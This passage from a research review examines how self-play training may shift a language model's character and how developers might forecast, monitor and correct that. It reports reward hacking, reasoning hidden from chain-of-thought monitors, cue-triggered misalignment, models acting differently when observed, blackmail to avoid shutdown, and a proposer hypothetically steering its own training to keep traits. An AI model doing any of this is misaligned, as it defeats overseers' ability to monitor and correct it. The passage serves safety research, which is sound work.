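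Predicting the final character of a single run is even harder. Zhong's 60 self-grading runs ended with such different characters that an average would describe almost none of them. Sometimes the general type is predictable even if the details aren't. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, with no change to their weights. In the three runs aimed at happiness, Gemini gave itself a named persona every time, while GPT-4o became a plain "I" twice and "a joyful and adaptive digital being" once.

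### What a usable forecast would need

The tasks don't exist before training, so a forecaster would have to start the training to generate some. Short pilot runs could use the same proposer, rewards and penalty as the full run. Every few steps, researchers would project the new tasks and answers onto persona vectors for the traits they cared about, and check whether rewarded answers scored higher than unrewarded ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such vectors stay informative across checkpoints and post-training stages, so the original vectors might remain useful for a while, but a long run would need new ones.

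Projection may not provide much advance warning. Nghiem and colleagues used trait directions to monitor 24 fine-tuning runs in which the model began to behave badly. In 16 runs, the monitor's warning came at the same checkpoint as the bad behaviour. It came earlier in four runs and later in four. The pilot would have to show a trend that the forecaster could extend.

Each pilot would also need to be repeated with several seeds (different random numbers). Two of the eight runs that used Advantage Alignment, a method meant to keep models cooperative, produced greedy models. If the true rate is one in four, there is a 42 per cent chance (0.75³) that none of three pilot runs would show the problem. For an outcome that occurs in one run out of 20, a developer would need 59 pilot runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. That many runs would be practical only with small models or very short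 runs.

Small models may be a reasonable substitute for larger ones in predicting these changes. Hunter and colleagues also trained their models with RL, and the best predictor of its side effects was again the effect of the same training on other models, with a correlation of 0.63. Supervised fine-tuning for the same traits had a different pattern of side effects, so an imitation run that takes less compute would be a poor stand-in for self-play. But they ran each combination of model, method and trait only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs, and the RL runs lasted at most 15 steps.

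The pilots should also include a comparison group of copies trained on puzzles written by people, because fine-tuning itself can change a model's behaviour. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on data meant to teach no particular trait, it refused slightly fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user. Their other fine-tuning runs tended to move the model the same way, towards its base version.

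No published study seems to have forecast a language model's character before self-play and then checked the result. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, and Hunter and colleagues used RL with fixed prompts and an outside judge. Someone could run an inexpensive first test by repeating Shao and colleagues' 200-step Absolute Zero runs with ten seeds, pausing at step 50 to record a predicted range for safety at step 200. The method would be worth using only if it predicted safety better than simply assuming that it will keep falling at the same rate.

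## Can the changes be detected and corrected?

A developer who can't predict how self-play will change a model can still look for changes during and after training. They can first check the tasks the proposer writes, then the saved checkpoints, the model's written reasoning and finally the finished model. Researchers developed most of these checks for ordinary fine-tuning and RL, so we have to work out what they would catch in self-play.

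### Reading the proposed tasks

The developer can screen each batch of tasks before the model trains on it and throw out any that ask for malware or that the solver could pass by fooling the checker. A long run produces too many tasks for people to read, so another model would have to screen most of them while people checked a sample.

A developer could also track simple counts, such as the share of puzzles about hacking in each batch, and stop the run to find out why if that share rose. Logging the solver's refusals separately from its wrong answers would also help, since both can earn the proposer the same reward.

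Checks like these can reveal that a proposer is writing worse tasks. Li, Huang and colleagues examined the mathematics problems their models had written and found growing numbers of invalid questions. But Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the puzzles written by an Absolute Zero model that had become less safe. If the cause was a lack of requests that called for a refusal, a search for bad tasks would have missed it. The developer would have to decide in advance what the tasks should include and check for gaps.

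Innocent-looking data can also change a model, as the lists of numbers did in subliminal learning. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) mentions another case, in which training on unpopular tastes in art caused broad misalignment. Reviewers who read the tasks will therefore find mainly the obvious problems.

### Measuring traits at each checkpoint

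Next, developers can give every checkpoint the same tests. Shao and colleagues did this with harmful requests and saw safety decline gradually over 200 steps. Developers can also track traits inside the model with persona vectors, or with the broader Assistant Axis, which measures how close the model is to its usual Assistant character.

To find the axis, researchers in a project at Anthropic asked three openly available models to play 275 characters. Like a persona vector, the axis is the difference between two average activations, one from when the model acts as the Assistant and one from when it plays the other characters. Evaluators, consultants and analysts lie near the Assistant's end, and ghosts, hermits and leviathans lie near the other. The axis also matched the main way the characters differed from each other.

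The researchers found a very similar axis in the base versions of some of these models. So a developer could probably use the axis on models like the main Absolute Zero ones, which began self-play without any post-training.

When the researchers pushed the models' activations away from the Assistant's end of the axis, the models more readily took on other identities, and some invented human life stories for themselves. Pushing toward the Assistant's end made them better at resisting 1,100 attempts to get harmful answers by giving them a different persona. In another test, a model's position on the axis after the first message helped predict whether it would comply with a harmful request later in the conversation, and models near the Assistant's end rarely complied.

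The axis can also be used to limit changes in a model's character, through a method called activation capping. The researchers measured the normal range of activations along the axis, then kept the model's activations within it. This roughly halved harmful responses to the persona attacks without lowering scores on capability tests. But capping works while the model is running and doesn't change its weights, so it would restrain a changed character without repairing it.

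These experiments tracked models during conversations, not during training. To use the axis in self-play, a developer would run the same conversations with each checkpoint and see whether the model's average position on the axis moved. The results would depend heavily on the choice of conversations, because coding kept the models close to the Assistant's end, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature made them drift. A model measured only on Python puzzles might look stable and still behave differently with a distressed user.

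The axis measures how much a model resembles an assistant, not how good its character is. A model that learned to claim all the coins in a bargaining game might stay near the Assistant end throughout training, so the developer would also need to test whether it takes advantage of people when it has something to gain.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning has provided some of the clearest warnings so far, such as when GPT-OSS wrote "let's cheat" before it cheated. In self-play, it could be especially useful for monitoring the proposer, since it might show why the proposer chose a puzzle that looks ordinary.

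Reading a model's written reasoning works as a check only if the model needs to write down the thoughts that matter and doesn't tailor them to the reader. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning showed, which suggested the second condition was fairly safe. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) reported that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that RL and model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. Self-play with RL uses both. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve.

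The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its tests of models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties monitors rely on are weakening. The underlying research, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. One test measured the hardest mathematics problems a model could solve without writing any working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes at most, while GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40, according to a Chinese news report on the research, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

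In a puzzle-writing loop, the proposer may need much less hidden reasoning to choose a puzzle that suits it than a model needs to solve a competition problem, because the choice is probably easier. A blank or innocent explanation would therefore be weak evidence that nothing else influenced the choice. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives the decline of written reasoning as one reason for Anthropic to work more on monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

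A model may also keep writing down its reasoning, but in language that other readers can't follow. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) shows why RL allows this. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing keeps the words before it close to ordinary English, and the paper proves that the drift has no upper limit. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does limit the drift, because the model must keep imitating its examples.

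Sullivan and Koller then trained three small base models on school mathematics, five times with RL and five times with SFT. They cut the models' reasoning short at different points and asked other models to guess the final answer from what was left, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after RL than after SFT. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

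This is probably because Qwen had less to learn. Before training, its first answer was right 41 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for Llama and 2 per cent for Gemma. RL mainly brought out what Qwen could already do, while the other two had to find new ways of working. Copies of Llama or Gemma from different RL runs also had more trouble following each other than copies trained with SFT did. Each run seems to have changed the model in a different way, so a copy from another run wouldn't necessarily make a good monitor.

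The predictions for self-play are therefore mixed. Chae and colleagues found that Absolute Zero mostly helps a model find solutions already within its reach, and Sullivan and Koller saw little drift in that situation. But the proposer is also supposed to keep finding harder tasks, and a long run that taught the model new skills would be more likely to produce reasoning that people can't read.

Sullivan and Koller also argue that developers can't prevent drift without giving up some reward. They prove a theorem to this effect but haven't tested it. The theorem doesn't rule out a model that is both highly accurate and readable, because their measure of drift covers the model's answers as well as its reasoning. If people get a problem right 90 per cent of the time, a model that gets it right 99.9 per cent of the time counts as having drifted, even if it explains itself in perfect English. The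 measured drift grows without limit as the model's chance of a wrong answer approaches zero.

### Auditing the finished model

Testing the finished model is the last chance to find a problem before release, but a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful chat. Both models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions for emergent misalignment. When the researchers asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2 per cent, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming.

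Later training on good examples reduced the problem but did not fully remove it. The researchers took a version of GPT-4o trained only on insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. With the Python instruction, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as without the instruction. Even a tester who knew which instruction to use would need about 730 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

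All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In the one most like self-play, GPT-4.1 followed an instruction to answer trivia questions wrongly, then trained on those answers with the instruction still in place. When it later received the same instruction with unrelated questions, 11.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6 per cent for a copy trained on another model's wrong answers. Training on its own answers seems to have been safer for GPT-4.1 than training on another model's, but a similar comparison with a Qwen model showed no reliable benefit.

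There is also some evidence from RL. *Conditional misalignment* describes an Anthropic study of reward hacking in which a model that had learned to cheat then received safety training on chat-like prompts. It behaved well in chat afterwards, but up to 70 per cent of the earlier misbehaviour remained on some tests where it worked as an agent.

For a model trained by self-play, the obvious cues are the prompts for its two roles and the rules of its games. The developer wrote these and can reuse them in an audit, for example by asking for ordinary advice in the middle of a bargaining game. Other cues could be hidden in the tasks the model wrote for itself, which is a good reason to save them all. Auditors could randomly sample these tasks from different stages of training and add ordinary questions to them.

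Asking the model about itself takes less effort and is surprisingly informative. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to repair them with correct answers or secure code. They asked each version how harmful, honest and trustworthy it was, and separately measured how harmful its answers could get. Across 15 versions, the rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.79.

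The self-ratings were too generous after the repair, though. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' average rating of their own harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The smaller models accounted for most of this gap. A high self-rating of harmfulness is a reason to investigate, but a low one after corrective training is only weak evidence that the model is harmless.

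### Keeping the model close to where it started

The most common way to limit unwanted change during RL is to penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy saved before training. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to possible answers. For each answer, you divide its new probability by its old one and take the logarithm, then average these logarithms over the answers the new model gives. β sets the size of the penalty for this difference.

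Suppose a model can't solve a puzzle but can use a trick that fools the checker. The trick earns a reward of 1 and an honest attempt earns 0. The reference model uses the trick 10 per cent of the time.

| How often the new model uses the trick | Average reward | KL | Score if β = 1 | Score if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.76 | −0.86 | 0.72 |

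The model scores best by using the trick about 23 per cent of the time when β, the weight of the penalty, is 1, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time when β is 0.1. The penalty can make cheating less attractive, but it doesn't reward honesty, and a developer who wants the model to learn a lot will be tempted to keep β small.

Penalising a model for departing from the reference model's answers also may not preserve the reference model's character, because the penalty normally covers only the prompts used in training. If a model practises on Python puzzles, the penalty doesn't cover changes in how it treats a customer or a frightened user.

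KL also measures how much probabilities change, regardless of how much the change matters. If a model that used to begin half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly" now always begins with "Sure", that alone gives a KL of 0.69. If the same model used to sabotage its user's work once in a million answers and now does it once in a hundred, the KL is only 0.08. The penalty would penalize the harmless change more than eight times as much as the dangerous one.

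A KL penalty can also block useful learning. Kaczér and colleagues taught a model arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score from almost nothing to between 30 and 38 per cent on the three altered versions of the task. With their KL penalty, the model learned essentially nothing. The penalty did no harm when they taught a model to answer questions in Faroese. But a self-play run meant to find strategies no human has tried may well need to move the model far from the reference model, which the penalty discourages.

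### Adding good examples during training

Another approach is to keep reminding the model how it should behave. Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. Two of the defences added 5 per cent more training data, taken from ordinary, harmless conversations. The researchers also tested most of the defences during RL on school mathematics, using a smaller Qwen model that answered 66.3 per cent of the problems correctly before training.

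The table averages the results for the four bad datasets. The last column shows how well the smaller model learned mathematics.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Mathematics score after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Adding an "evil" persona vector during training | 0.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 91.0% |
| Random good examples | 2.2% | 91.3% |
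| Selected good examples | 1.0% | not tested |

Adding the evil vector during training, like inoculation prompting, reduces how much the weights need to change. This was the best defence in supervised fine-tuning, but in RL the model has to find good answers itself, and the added vector seems to have stopped it from doing so.

Kaczér and colleagues selected the good examples by looking for answers that were much less likely under models deliberately trained to be misaligned than under the original model. Training on these answers counteracts a bad persona most strongly. They left out refusals because too many of them made the model's other answers less coherent.

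Mixing in good examples looks like the most practical choice for self-play, since a developer can alternate batches of puzzles with batches of ordinary conversation. But the results don't show that 5 per cent would be enough. The RL test used harmless mathematics problems and measured only whether the model could still learn, not whether the examples would protect a model rewarded for bluffing. Mixing good and bad data is also one of the methods in *Conditional misalignment* that left models misaligned only in response to certain cues. Kaczér and colleagues used eight questions in three formats each, which could easily have missed this kind of misalignment.

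### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Anthropic has had more success with examples that explain why an action is right. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. On three tests of this kind, the model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

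In the first attempt, training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did the right thing only lowered the rate to 15 per cent. When the answers also discussed the assistant's values and its reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these answers lowered it to about 1 per cent.

An even more effective dataset put the user in the dilemma instead. The user asked for advice on a problem, such as whether to break a rule to achieve something worthwhile, and the assistant gave a careful answer based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act and why. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data as from 85 million tokens of dilemmas that more closely resembled the test. The model also did better on a broader audit. Most of the benefit depended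 on a final step in which Claude checked each answer against the constitution and rewrote it. Without the rewriting, the model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped, together reducing the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an AI should behave before giving them the usual alignment examples. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed.

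This suggests that a developer should establish a model's character before self-play starts, and explain to the model the reasons behind it. The improvements from *Teaching Claude Why* survived a later period of RL, and the models kept improving. But that RL rewarded harmless behaviour, which fit the character the models had already been taught, whereas a bluffing game would reward deception. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

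Anthropic's later assessment was also less hopeful. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results. *Teaching Claude Why* had also found that training on dilemmas close to its tests improved the scores without making the model much better elsewhere. The effects of training on its advice data did carry over to quite different situations, but the researchers could check only a limited number of them. Lindsey's more general judgement is safer to plan around, especially for self-play, which may take a model into situations that nobody thought to test.

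Correction seems to work best when someone has already identified and measured the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents hadn't used. They beat methods devised by 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. If self-play made a model more deceptive in a way that existing tests could measure, a developer would have a reasonable chance of reducing the deception. The repair might still be partial, as it was when Shao and colleagues tried to restore the safety of an Absolute Zero model.

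### When the model chooses its own lessons

In ordinary training, people choose the tasks and the model influences only its responses. A model that also proposes tasks influences what it will practise next and so, to some extent, what it will become. This makes changes harder to detect and correct, because the model being corrected helps to write its own training data.

Most of what follows is argument, because the relevant experiments are scarce. An Absolute Zero proposer can influence what the solver learns without intending to. Suppose the solver gets a quarter of the puzzles right, whether they are about sorting lists or computer security. Each kind of puzzle earns the proposer 0.75, so the reward favors neither. If the proposer happens to write 99 sorting puzzles for every security puzzle, the solver will get very little practice at security. A bad habit that appears only in security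 work could then last through the whole run because training rarely touches it. The old puzzles in the proposer's prompt could help keep the imbalance going.

A model might also deliberately preserve a trait by avoiding tasks that would train it away. It would lose no reward as long as other tasks gave as much reward. The model's own tasks would then put no pressure on the trait, though KL penalties and added examples would still put some.

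To design training data that protects its character, a model would have to care about its future traits and know which tasks would change them. There is some evidence for the first condition. Vaugrante and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which models behaved as their trainers wanted when they thought they were being observed, and differently when they didn't. The models tested so far don't seem to meet the second condition. In *Alignment Forecasting*, models that tried to predict how fine-tuning would change their own behaviour did slightly worse than guessing.

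Zhong's self-grading runs produced very different results, which shows that a model's choices can greatly affect what it becomes. But those models chose their rewards, not their tasks, and the differences between them look more accidental than planned. There is also no sign that the Absolute Zero proposer was steering its own development.

Developers can reduce the proposer's influence without waiting for better evidence. They could reserve a fixed share of training for tasks written by people, or set quotas for different subjects. They could also use a frozen copy of the original model as the proposer. This would stop changes in the solver from affecting the choice of tasks, but the frozen copy might run out of useful tasks as the solver improved.

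A fairly simple experiment could test for deliberate steering. Researchers would give a model a harmless trait, such as a fondness for rhyme, and start several self-play runs in which ordinary training tends to erode it. In half of the runs, they would tell the proposer, but not the solver, that it likes this trait and wants to keep it. If the trait lasted longer in those runs, the researchers could train a fresh copy of the rhyming model on the puzzles saved from them. If that copy also kept rhyming for longer, the proposer must have protected the trait through the puzzles it chose.
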